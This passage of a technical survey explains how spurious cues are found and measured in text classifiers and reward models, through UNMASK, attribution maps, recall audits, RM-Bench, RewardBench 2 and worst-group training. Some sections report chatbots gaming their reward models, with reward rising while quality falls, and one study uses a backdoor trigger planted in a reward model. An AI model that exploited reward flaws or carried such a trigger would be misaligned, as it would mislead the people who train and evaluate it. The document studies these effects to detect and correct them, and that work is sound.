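The search can start with the training data, by counting which features accompany which labels. A common measure is the odds ratio. In MultiNLI, the sentence-inference data set described earlier, about 316 of every 1,000 contradictions have a negation word such as "never" in the hypothesis, compared with about 139 of every 1,000 other pairs. The odds are 316 to 684 for contradictions and 139 to 861 for other pairs, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.86. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives this figure for "never" alone in its introduction,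 but for a list of 21 negation words in its detailed results.

Showing that a model uses a cue requires counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the cue, like the cow on grass and on sand. An odds ratio describes only the data, and a model trained on that data may not use the feature, either because it is too rare to affect training or because the model found a better one. Comparing the model's answers on cases with and without the cue can also mislead. If hypotheses with "never" tend to be short and the model relies on length, its answers will correlate with "never" even though deleting the word would not change them.

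### Tests that people write by hand

To build a *contrast set*, someone who knows the task makes small changes to existing test cases, usually so that the correct label changes. To build a *behavioural checklist*, someone lists the abilities a model should have and writes test cases for each, often from templates. HANS and HateCheck work roughly this way. Ravuru and Srivastava cite Gardner and colleagues (2020) for contrast sets and Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) for checklists, and they consider templates effective for targeted tests but brittle.

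Because a person decides the right answers, these tests can deliberately include members without the cue, as HateCheck does with implicit hate. But they miss whatever their author didn't think of. Contrast sets have less of this problem. If an editor turns a contradiction into an entailment by changing two words, the sentence's incidental features stay in place, including ones the editor never noticed. A model that relies on any of them will tend to keep its old answer. The developer then knows that something is wrong, but not which cue is responsible.

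### Attribution maps

An attribution method scores how much each pixel or word in one input contributes to a trained model's output. For images, the scores form a map that highlights the important regions. In a 2016 demonstration, such maps showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

Reading thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues cluster the heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns instead. This method doesn't require anyone to name a cue beforehand, but a person must still look at a highlighted region and recognise it as a cue.

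Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find an unknown shortcut. They planted one of three cues in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class trained with the cue. They considered a model to have the shortcut if over 85% switched, and to be normal if under 10% switched for every class and cue.

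They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model. They tested attribution maps, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies, and a method that ranks training cases by their influence on an answer. When the tester knew the cue and used images that contained it, the maps and the concept method could find the tag and the stripes, but they did less well with the blur. The maps also sometimes wrongly suggested that a normal model relied on the cue.

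The more relevant test used images without the cue, since a developer who doesn't know the cue might examine such images. If both models' explanations look alike on them, the developer gets no warning. None of the methods could conclusively reveal the shortcut on these images. This is not surprising for maps, because a tag missing from an X-ray has no pixels to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been told about possible cues did not detect the shortcut with any of the methods. Among those who had been told, only the concept method helped, and only when the cue was visible.

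*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation. But these evaluations rely on comparing models with and without the shortcut. A developer usually has only one model and doesn't know whether it has the shortcut.

### Groups of errors

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. The radiologist did this by eye when noticing that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. Automatic versions need labelled cases, the model's answers and often its internal activity. Sohoni and colleagues (2022), for example, cluster the model's internal representations and treat each cluster as a possible subgroup. Other methods treat the cases that a first model got wrong as the group that needs attention.

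Clustering a model's errors can find members without the cue even if nobody can say what the cue is. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the clusters are only numbers, so a person still has to work out what the cases in each cluster have in common. A cluster of errors may also consist of cases that are hard, rare or badly labelled.

A more serious limitation is that error-based methods need visible errors, and a model that has memorised its exceptions makes few on the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava had to leave out one such method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for it to work. Keyword sampling, described earlier, also hides errors.

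### UNMASK, step by step

UNMASK searches the data for cues and tests whether the model uses them. It needs a labelled training set and a trained text classifier. It works as follows on MultiNLI.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that are irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. This step produced 625 candidates.
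2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each line does what its description says, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. A program runs every pattern on all 5,000 pairs and splits them 70 to 30. On the larger part, it tests each pattern against each of the three labels with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of so strong an association arising by chance. That makes 516 tests, and about 26 would pass a 5% threshold by luck alone, so the program applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. The odds ratio must also be at least 1.5.
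4. The surviving patterns must pass again on the held-out 30%. The program discards patterns that occur in over 90% of a label's cases, since these may be part of the label's definition, and ranks the rest by odds ratio, frequency and precision. The top ten go forward.
5. For each pattern, the program takes the pairs that have the cue but a different label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often there than on pairs without the cue, the pattern passes the screen.
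6. GPT-4o edits pairs that have both the cue and the label so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The program checks that the pattern now returns false, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the intended answer.
7. The last step measures the shift in the probability that the classifier gives to the label:

Δp = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair)

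The pattern counts as exploited if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a related model that was pretrained more thoroughly. Each pattern got the same verdict with all three training seeds. The table lists five of the ten patterns, and the shifts it shows appear to be for BERT.

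| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of label's pairs with it | Edited pairs | Average Δp (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
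| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

A high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses the cue. The fourth row is good evidence of this, because both classifiers received the same 78 edited pairs, and BERT's answers clearly shifted while RoBERTa's did not. Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to make the point, but it is a poor example. Judging by the published percentages, its odds ratio of 10.01 rests on about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. The average shift was about as large as for patterns that passed the test, and with only 27 edited pairs the test had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

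That comparison also helps with edits that may have changed the correct label. A graduate student checked 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits and judged that five had done so. If 10% of all edits changed the label and the classifier responded correctly every time, the average probability could drop by up to 10 points without any shortcut. All five were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", so the real effect is probably smaller. Changed labels can hardly explain BERT's shift where RoBERTa's answers stayed the same, but they could explain part of it for the six patterns that both models use.

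An edit can also remove too little. In the paper's example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The pattern returns false because "cannot" isn't on the list, but the sentence still contains a negation, so the output of a classifier that relies on negation in general might not change. An edit can remove too much when a pair contains several patterns, because UNMASK removes them all together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each shift as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

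On two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found strong associations between labels and words such as "terrible" or "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. It could test five of these patterns on one set and eight on the other, and BERT relied on none of them. When an edit removed the word but kept the sentiment, the average probability changed by less than one percentage point. Sentiment words are part of what makes a review negative, but BERT evidently didn't need any particular one to recognise the sentiment. This check used only one model and one seed.

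### What the discovered cues were good for

Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the classifiers, using the patterns to mark which training cases contain each cue. The best method on HANS raised BERT's accuracy from 52.41% to 64.99% and RoBERTa's from 74.48% to 78.56%. Much of this gain may not require UNMASK. In a comparison that used a different retraining method, single words picked by simple statistics brought BERT to about 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK's patterns, though the word-based result comes from a single seed.

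CivilComments has 16 groups, one for each combination of its two labels and the eight identities that comments mention. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 58.97% to 71.84% for BERT and from 55.66% to 72.12% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) had reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand. UNMASK found six of the eight identities without hand labels, missing "male" and "female". Here the single-word statistics found only insults and reached 64.8%.

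A list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of the ten cues on CivilComments. Removing the insults, together with any other listed cues, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, although the edited comments were supposed to remain toxic. Insults are surely part of what makes many comments toxic, so calling them spurious seems wrong, as it does for the word "not" in sentiment classification. The pipeline can show that BERT overuses insults, but a person has to decide whether they belong to the category.

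The experiments on MultiNLI are also a weak test of finding *unknown* cues. Word overlap and negation have been in the literature since 2018 and 2019, so GPT-4o's training data probably covers them. The prompt itself mentions word overlap and length ratios as things a pattern may check.

### Cues that no simple pattern can express

Every UNMASK pattern has to be a short program that gives a definite answer. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic, style and anything else that depends on meaning. If the search finds nothing, the data may still contain cues that depend on meaning.

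This matters for reward models, whose cues often involve tone. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first four steps on RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs for evaluating reward models. In the safety section, an apology was strongly associated with the chosen answer (odds ratio 25.5). In the section on staying focused, answers of over 300 words were associated with rejection (odds ratio 6.39). In the section on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues passed.

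They describe some of these results as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model here, so the results concern only the data. Some of the associations are also desirable, since declining is often the right response to an unsafe request. Because RewardBench 2 is a benchmark, a cue in it mainly shows how a model could score well without judging quality.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes cues in ordinary language instead of code and tests them on actual reward models. The method starts with a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. A small language model, the explainer, proposes behaviours that might account for the difference in score, such as restating the user's situation. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one. If the behaviour does account for the difference,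 the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. He, Wu and colleagues use the results to train the explainer to prefer proposals that pass both tests.

Each explainer made three proposals per pair on 300 new pairs. The trained explainer did best on one reward model, where 48.44% of its proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o without that training. If any movement in the expected direction counts as a pass, edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

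Passing also doesn't make a behaviour a shortcut. One prompt asked why cattle can fly, and an answer's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03 when the edit put a plain statement that they can't at the beginning. That is an improvement. To find suspicious behaviours, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and used another language model to filter and combine the proposals. Six remained:

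- padding
- polished, formal wording
- repeating the user's context
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

It would be hard to write most of these as a line of Python.

He and colleagues then added these behaviours to rejected answers and retrained the reward model on the modified data. Its score on a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models rose from 70.22% to 78.70%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.22%, so the discovered cues account for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. This repair has the same weakness as the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues, since the answer with the added cue is always the rejected one.

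*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder* instead of descriptions. This is a network that converts a model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. It learns to reconstruct the original activity from as few non-zero numbers as possible. Ideally, each number then stands for one recognisable feature, whereas the features overlap in the original activity.

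The study looks for inputs that mislead a reward model by editing pairs of answers that the model had ranked correctly. One method finds the words that most affect the score, has GPT-4o reword them, and repeats this until the model prefers the worse answer. Another adds a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. A third uses a trigger word that an attacker planted during training. The study then trains a small classifier to distinguish edited pairs from originals, using the absolute differences between the two answers' lists of numbers in each pair.

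For one of the four reward models, the classifier recognised reworded pairs from a standard safety data set with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% (about chance) when it used the original activity. But the classifier needs examples of each kind of edit, so the researcher has to choose the type of cue in advance. The study reports that the advantage also held for new variants of the edits, but this doesn't cover types of cue nobody has thought of. The classifier may also be partly recognising GPT-4o's wording, which only the edited pairs contain. A fairer test would include reworded pairs that did not change the reward model's preference.

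Detecting a misleading input was easier than correcting its score. A learned correction restored the right preference for 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the reworded pairs. Fein and colleagues found a similar limit with agreement.

### Are false alarms easier to find than missed members?

Several of these methods tend to find cues that cause false alarms. An attribution map can highlight only what is in the image. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their shortcuts by adding the cue to images of other classes, which tests for false alarms. UNMASK's screen in step 5 also tests for them, by looking for cases that have the cue but not the label.

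A cue can cause misses without causing any false alarms. In the earlier example with 2,000 cases, the classifier that required both the cue and the defining property missed members without the cue, but it flagged none of the 50 non-members with the cue and none of the 950 without it. UNMASK's screen would drop the pattern because the two false-alarm rates are the same.

The edits in step 6 work in the opposite direction. They remove the cue from a member but keep it in the category, so a large drop in probability shows directly that the classifier may miss such cases. RewardExplainer's removal test does this for good answers. These edits are the most useful part of either method for finding missed members, and they don't require collecting real members without the cue.

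Correcting for a cue can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's patterns with three simpler ways of finding cues, using the same retraining method for all four. With UNMASK's patterns, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments for each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments for each, by up to 5.9 points. It had learned to give less weight to the mention of a group, which reduced false alarms but made it miss more of the abuse aimed at that group.

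A developer who mainly cares about missed members could skip UNMASK's screen and test every pattern with edits. The screen is meant to avoid unnecessary edits, but producing and checking the edits for all ten patterns on MultiNLI cost only about $7.

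## How is the share of missed members measured?

Recall is the right measure of missed members, but it is harder to obtain than accuracy or precision because it depends on the number of all true members, including those nobody has found. Overall accuracy is a very poor measure of missed members, especially when members are rare. If 14,000 of a million posts are hateful, a filter that flags nothing is right 98.6% of the time and misses every hateful post. Precision doesn't help either, because it covers only flagged cases.

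### Test sets made of cases that somebody already caught

If a developer tests a classifier only on cases that the same classifier flagged, its measured recall will be 100% no matter how many members it misses. Few developers do exactly this, but they often take test cases from an older classifier, a keyword search or users' complaints. If those sources depend on the same cue, measured recall will still be too high.

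Suppose 80% of members carry a cue. An old classifier and its replacement each find 95% of the members with the cue and 5% of the others, so each has a true recall of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%. The developer tests the replacement on the members that the old classifier caught, 98.7% of which carry the cue. If the two classifiers make their errors independently within each group, the replacement finds 94% of the members in this test.

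Such a test set also understates improvements. A classifier that found 95% of members both with and without the cue would score 95% on this test, only about one point more than the replacement, although its true recall would be 18 points higher.

### Recall by subgroup and worst-group accuracy

*Recall by subgroup* applies the usual formula to one part of the category at a time:

recall in group *g* = flagged members of *g* / all members of *g*

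*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy of any group when the whole test set is divided by label and attribute. In the earlier example with 2,000 cases, the rule that follows only the cue has an overall accuracy of 92.5% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

In a group that contains only members, accuracy equals recall. But the group with the lowest accuracy may consist of non-members, and its errors are then false alarms. Looking at the groups of members separately shows the misses.

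In recent work, average accuracy is still higher than accuracy on the worst group. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, and tested it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. It preferred the correct answer in 66.9% of pairs overall. The figure was 87.6% when the correct answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, but only 42.4%, below the 50% expected by chance, when the incorrect answer was.

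They then changed the weight of each training pair and retrained the model. Accuracy on the difficult pairs rose to 56.6%, while overall accuracy went from 66.9% to 66.4%, so the average gave no sign of a large change. (They chose the weights by using the benchmark's own pairs, which makes this better evidence about averages than about the repair.)

Both measures need a group label for every test case, and the groups have to match the cue the model uses. Even moderately inaccurate labels can hide a complete failure. In the 2,000-case example, the rule finds all 900 members with the cue and none of the 100 without it. If one in five cue labels is wrong, the group marked "no cue" contains 80 members that lack the cue and 180 that have it, so its measured recall is 180 / 260, or 69%. Such errors are a serious concern for the studies of chest drains in which another classifier supplied the drain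 labels. If the groups have nothing to do with the cue, recall will be about 90% in all of them.

Small groups cause the opposite problem, because their measured accuracies are noisy and the lowest of them tends to be too low. With 16 groups of 50 cases each and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the lowest measured accuracy would average around 70% by chance alone.

### An audit of the unflagged items

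A developer can estimate recall without a ready-made test set by sampling what the classifier passed over. Consider a classifier that flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 items at a precision of 90%, and has therefore found 9,000 members. The developer draws 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged items at random, and people label them. They find 10 members. Each sampled item stands for 495 unflagged ones, so

missed members = 10 × 495 = 4,950

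recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 4,950) = 64.5%

The classifier misses about a third of the category, even though its overall accuracy is 99.4%.

Ten is a small count, so the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for a count of 10 runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, which corresponds to between 2,400 and 9,100 missed members and a recall between about 50% and 79%. Narrowing the recall interval to five percentage points either way would take about 80 found members, which would mean labelling about 16,000 items. Finding no members in a sample of 2,000 would still be compatible with nearly 1,500 misses.

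Labelling mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary test set. If the labellers wrongly call one non-member in 200 a member, they will produce about ten false finds in a sample of this size, as many as the audit found in total. A second person should therefore check every find. It is harder to notice when labellers miss a member. If they look for the same cue as the classifier, they will miss the same members, and the audit will overstate recall.

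Even a rough audit can reveal a weak subgroup. Suppose that eight of the ten missed members lack the cue, and that a review of the flagged items shows that only 5% of the 9,000 found members lack it. The classifier has found 450 members without the cue and missed about 3,960, so its recall for them is about 10%, compared with about 90% for members with the cue. The interval around the count of eight puts the lower recall between roughly 5% and 21%, so the estimate is imprecise but the recall is clearly poor.

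### Searching near known members

Labelling 2,000 items to find ten members takes a lot of work. Members are often more common among items that resemble known members or that the classifier almost flagged, so people who label those items find more members for the same effort.

Suppose that 40,000 of the unflagged items are near known members in this sense and contain 3,000 of the 4,950 missed members. The other 950,000 contain the remaining 1,950. If the developer samples 1,000 items from each part, the labellers can expect to find about 75 members in the near part and two in the far part. Treating these 77 finds as a random sample would imply 38,000 missed members and a recall of 19%. The correct calculation weights each find by the number of items it stands for, which is 40 in the near part and 950 in the far part:

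missed members = 75 × 40 + 2 × 950 = 4,900

Estimating recall from a weighted sample requires knowing each item's probability of entering the sample. If someone collected likely cases by browsing, the weights are unknown and the finds can't be used to estimate recall. Every item must also have some chance of being sampled. A developer who sampled only items near the known members would estimate 3,000 misses and a recall of 75%, because the sample would exclude the members that look least like the known ones.

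Sampling near known members is an efficient way to collect new training cases, but it does much less for measuring recall. In this example, it lowers the standard error of the estimated misses only from about 1,560 with random sampling to about 1,400, because the estimate depends so heavily on the two rare finds in the far part. The error is lowest, at about 1,200, when about 1,600 of the 2,000 labels are used in the far part, even though few members are found there.

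In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) automate the choice of sampling probabilities for categories as rare as one item in a million. Their method starts from a model's predictions of which items are members, updates the probabilities as labels arrive, and weights the results accordingly. They prove that the estimate converges on the true value as the number of labels grows. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adapts a similar idea to cases where very few items can be labelled.

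### Two tests for reward models

For a reward model, the equivalent of a missed member is a good answer that scores below a worse one. The Gemma result above was measured with *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test with roughly 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. The wrong chat answers contain planted factual errors. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with one wrong term, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong copy.

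Each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three *Easy* pairs, the same style in three *Normal* pairs, and the less elaborate style in three *Hard* pairs. In the Hard pairs, the model therefore has to choose a right answer that lacks the cue over a wrong one that has it.

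A model that prefers plain answers will also do well on the Hard pairs, so accuracy on them is not a complete measure of resistance to style. In the original results, the model SOLAR scored 57.5% on Easy pairs and 69.4% on Hard ones, the reverse of the usual order. A model unaffected by style would score about the same on all three kinds of pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a reward model score four answers to each prompt. Usually only one is right, so guessing gives 25% instead of the 50% expected with two answers. Most of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The six sections are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties".

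None of these sections deliberately varies style as RM-Bench does, and the search for hidden cues found surface patterns that accompany the right answer in some of them. The ties section comes closest to testing whether content outweighs everything else. One example is a request for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. The model has to score all the right answers above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

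The best reward model in the first RM-Bench results averaged 70.1%, with 46.6% on the Hard pairs. Scores have risen a great deal since then. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the results below in *Skill-RM*. Skill-RM is a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, that uses written criteria and checking tools to make its judgments. The paper gives no separate scores for the Hard pairs, but the RM-Bench average is the mean of the scores on the three kinds of pair, so it implies a minimum Hard score, shown in the last column.

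| Model | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench average (%) | Lowest possible Hard score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 78.4 |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 | 91.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B without the criteria and tools | 81.1 | 89.8 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 47.8 |

The best current models have overcome most of the style bias that this benchmark measures. The average for the model in the last row could reflect anything from a moderate bias to a Hard score below chance.

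RewardBench 2 appears rather insensitive to this bias. The Gemma-based model of Wang and colleagues scored 77.4% on it, about the same as the model in the last row, but scored almost 16 points lower on RM-Bench. The retraining raised its Hard score by 14 points but lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. The RewardBench 2 average also conceals weak spots. For example, the Skywork model in the first row scores 98.4% on staying on topic but 66.3% on precise instructions.

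### Do the scores predict the results of training?

People use these benchmarks to choose a reward model for training a chatbot. Whether a higher score leads to a better chatbot depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

RewardBench 2 scores predict well how reward models perform in best-of-*n* selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

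Malik and colleagues also trained a chatbot against each of 17 reward models. The chatbot started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Training against any of nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores between 49.8 and 68.7 raised this average to about 60, so a better RewardBench 2 score made no difference in this range. Three reward models with scores between 69.4 and 72.9 raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they were the best of all 17 at picking from 16 answers. Malik and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the three having a different base model from the chatbot. Two others, whose training data didn't match the prompts used to train the chatbot, also did worse than the nine.

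The team made three of the 17 reward models deliberately bad by training them on reversed preferences. Without those three, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between the benchmark score and the trained chatbot's result, for both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The mismatched models cause most of this negative correlation, so it doesn't mean that better scores are harmful. Still, a developer who chose the top model on either benchmark could do worse than one who chose a mediocre model that suited the chatbot.

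A likely reason for the difference is that in best-of-16 selection the reward model ranks ordinary answers, much as it does in the benchmarks, whereas training can produce answers unlike any in a fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues described this problem with training.

Other evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after training, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models, and the 0.55 was not quite statistically significant. Of the four, those with higher Hard scores in chat produced chatbots that depended less on style. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better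 chatbot. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make the answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable.

A benchmark that matches the intended use may predict results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained chatbots on multilingual prompts with 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained over 60%.

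A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason, and accuracy does not measure this. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. The first was right on 87.9% of pairs from RewardBench 2, and the second on 88.5%. A chatbot trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second got much worse even though its reward kept rising.

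Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons with a reference explanation. The reasons didn't match for 20.1% of the first model's correct choices and 36.7% of the second's, such as when a model praised a list but the real difference was empathy. These results fit the idea that the second model relied more on cues, but comparing two models can't establish it. Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

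*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) mentions that pessimistic scores predicted the quality of the trained chatbot better than averages did. Like worst-group measures, pessimistic scores emphasise a reward model's weak results. The finding makes sense if training pushes a chatbot towards responses that its reward model misjudges.

### When annotators disagree about membership

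All of these measures depend on the labels being right. Gehrmann tested language models on whether a summary is supported by its source article. Human annotators agreed with each other on this only 73% of the time. The models matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 matched each other in 89%.

Suppose that every case has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree with probability

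*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

which is 73% when *a* is about 0.84. Even a perfect judge would score only 84% against one annotator's labels, and a measured accuracy of 74% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 85%. Disagreement probably doesn't account for everything, because an older model trained on such labels matched them better than the language models did. That model may have learned the annotators' habits, however, along with the category.

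The assumption of a single right answer may be wrong. Annotators often correct careless mistakes on a second look, but they won't change judgements that reflect a different understanding of the category. Gehrmann cites several studies in which raters' culture and experience led to very different judgements. In such cases, part of the measured shortfall in recall comes from disagreement about what the category is.

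Reporting recall separately by level of agreement shows how large that part could be. Suppose three annotators label a test set, and a majority calls 1,000 cases members. They are unanimous about 700 and split two to one on 300. A classifier that finds 95% of the unanimous cases and half of the split ones has an overall recall of 81.5%. Of its 185 misses, 150 are cases where one annotator also said "not a member".

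If four of the ten missed members in the audit were disputed and none of the 9,000 found members were, leaving out those four would raise the estimated recall from 65% to 75%.

Discarding all disputed cases is risky. If some annotators rely on the cue themselves, the disputed cases may include a large share of the members without the cue, and a test set without them would again consist mostly of easy cases. Röttger and colleagues could discard them in HateCheck because there were very few. A CT scan can often settle a dispute over a collapsed lung, but the designer of a hate speech test set has to decide which annotators were right.

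## How far do more or better labelled examples help?

Collecting more data in the same way usually leaves a shortcut in place, because the new examples repeat the correlation. Suppose that 95% of cow pictures and 5% of other pictures show grass, and that the animal's visible features independently indicate the right answer in 90% of all pictures. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each piece of evidence a weight equal to its log-odds, which is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the grass and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the animal. A plainly visible cow on sand scores 2.20 − 2.94, which is about −0.7, so the classifier misses it. More pictures collected the same way would only bring the estimated weights closer to these values.

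More data of the same kind helps a model that has only memorised the exceptions to the cue, as in the earlier example where 1,000 cases were enough but 200 were not. It doesn't help if the model would rely on the cue just as much with unlimited data.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a reward model can learn to rely on a cue from preference data. The preferred answers may have more of the cue, or the cue may be correlated with a quality that raters care about, so that the model attributes some of that quality's effect to the cue. But if the model could represent exactly what raters care about, and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit would give the cue no weight. The cue keeps its weight by standing in for something the model represents badly, which is probably the normal situation.

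### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a group that makes up 1% of the data has little effect on an average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of *L*(θ, *g*)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, *g* for a group such as waterbirds on land, and *L*(θ, *g*) for the average loss over the training cases in that group. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses and can't exceed the largest of them, so this objective prepares the model for every possible mix. It requires a group label on every training case, so someone has to know the cue and mark where it occurs. The finished model doesn't need these labels.

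The team tested the method on three data sets. They made the first, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The category is blond hair and the cue is gender. In the third, MultiNLI, the cue is negation words.

| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training (%) | Worst group, new objective (%) | Worst group, new objective, stopped early (%) | Average, ordinary training (%) | Average, new objective, stopped early (%) |
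|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 97.3 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 81.4 |

The new objective alone changed almost nothing on CelebA and MultiNLI. A large network can fit every training case, and once the loss is near zero in all groups, the objective has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training before the network could memorise the small groups. On the image data, a heavy penalty on large weights also worked. Neither method was enough without the new objective, since ordinary training with early stopping reached only 6.7% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group.

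Reweighting makes the 56 training images of waterbirds on land count for more, but it adds no information about what other waterbirds on land look like. With the heavy penalty, accuracy in this group, the smallest in Waterbirds, was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method that needs far fewer group labels, because only a small held-out set has to be labelled by group. The method trains a network in the usual way, then freezes everything except the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. It then fits a new last layer by logistic regression on the held-out set, in which all groups are equally large.

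The method can work only if the earlier layers already contain the core feature, and they often do. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training, a ResNet-50 got 38.4% right in its worst group. With the test backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network got 94% right, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The first network could recognise the birds almost as well, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

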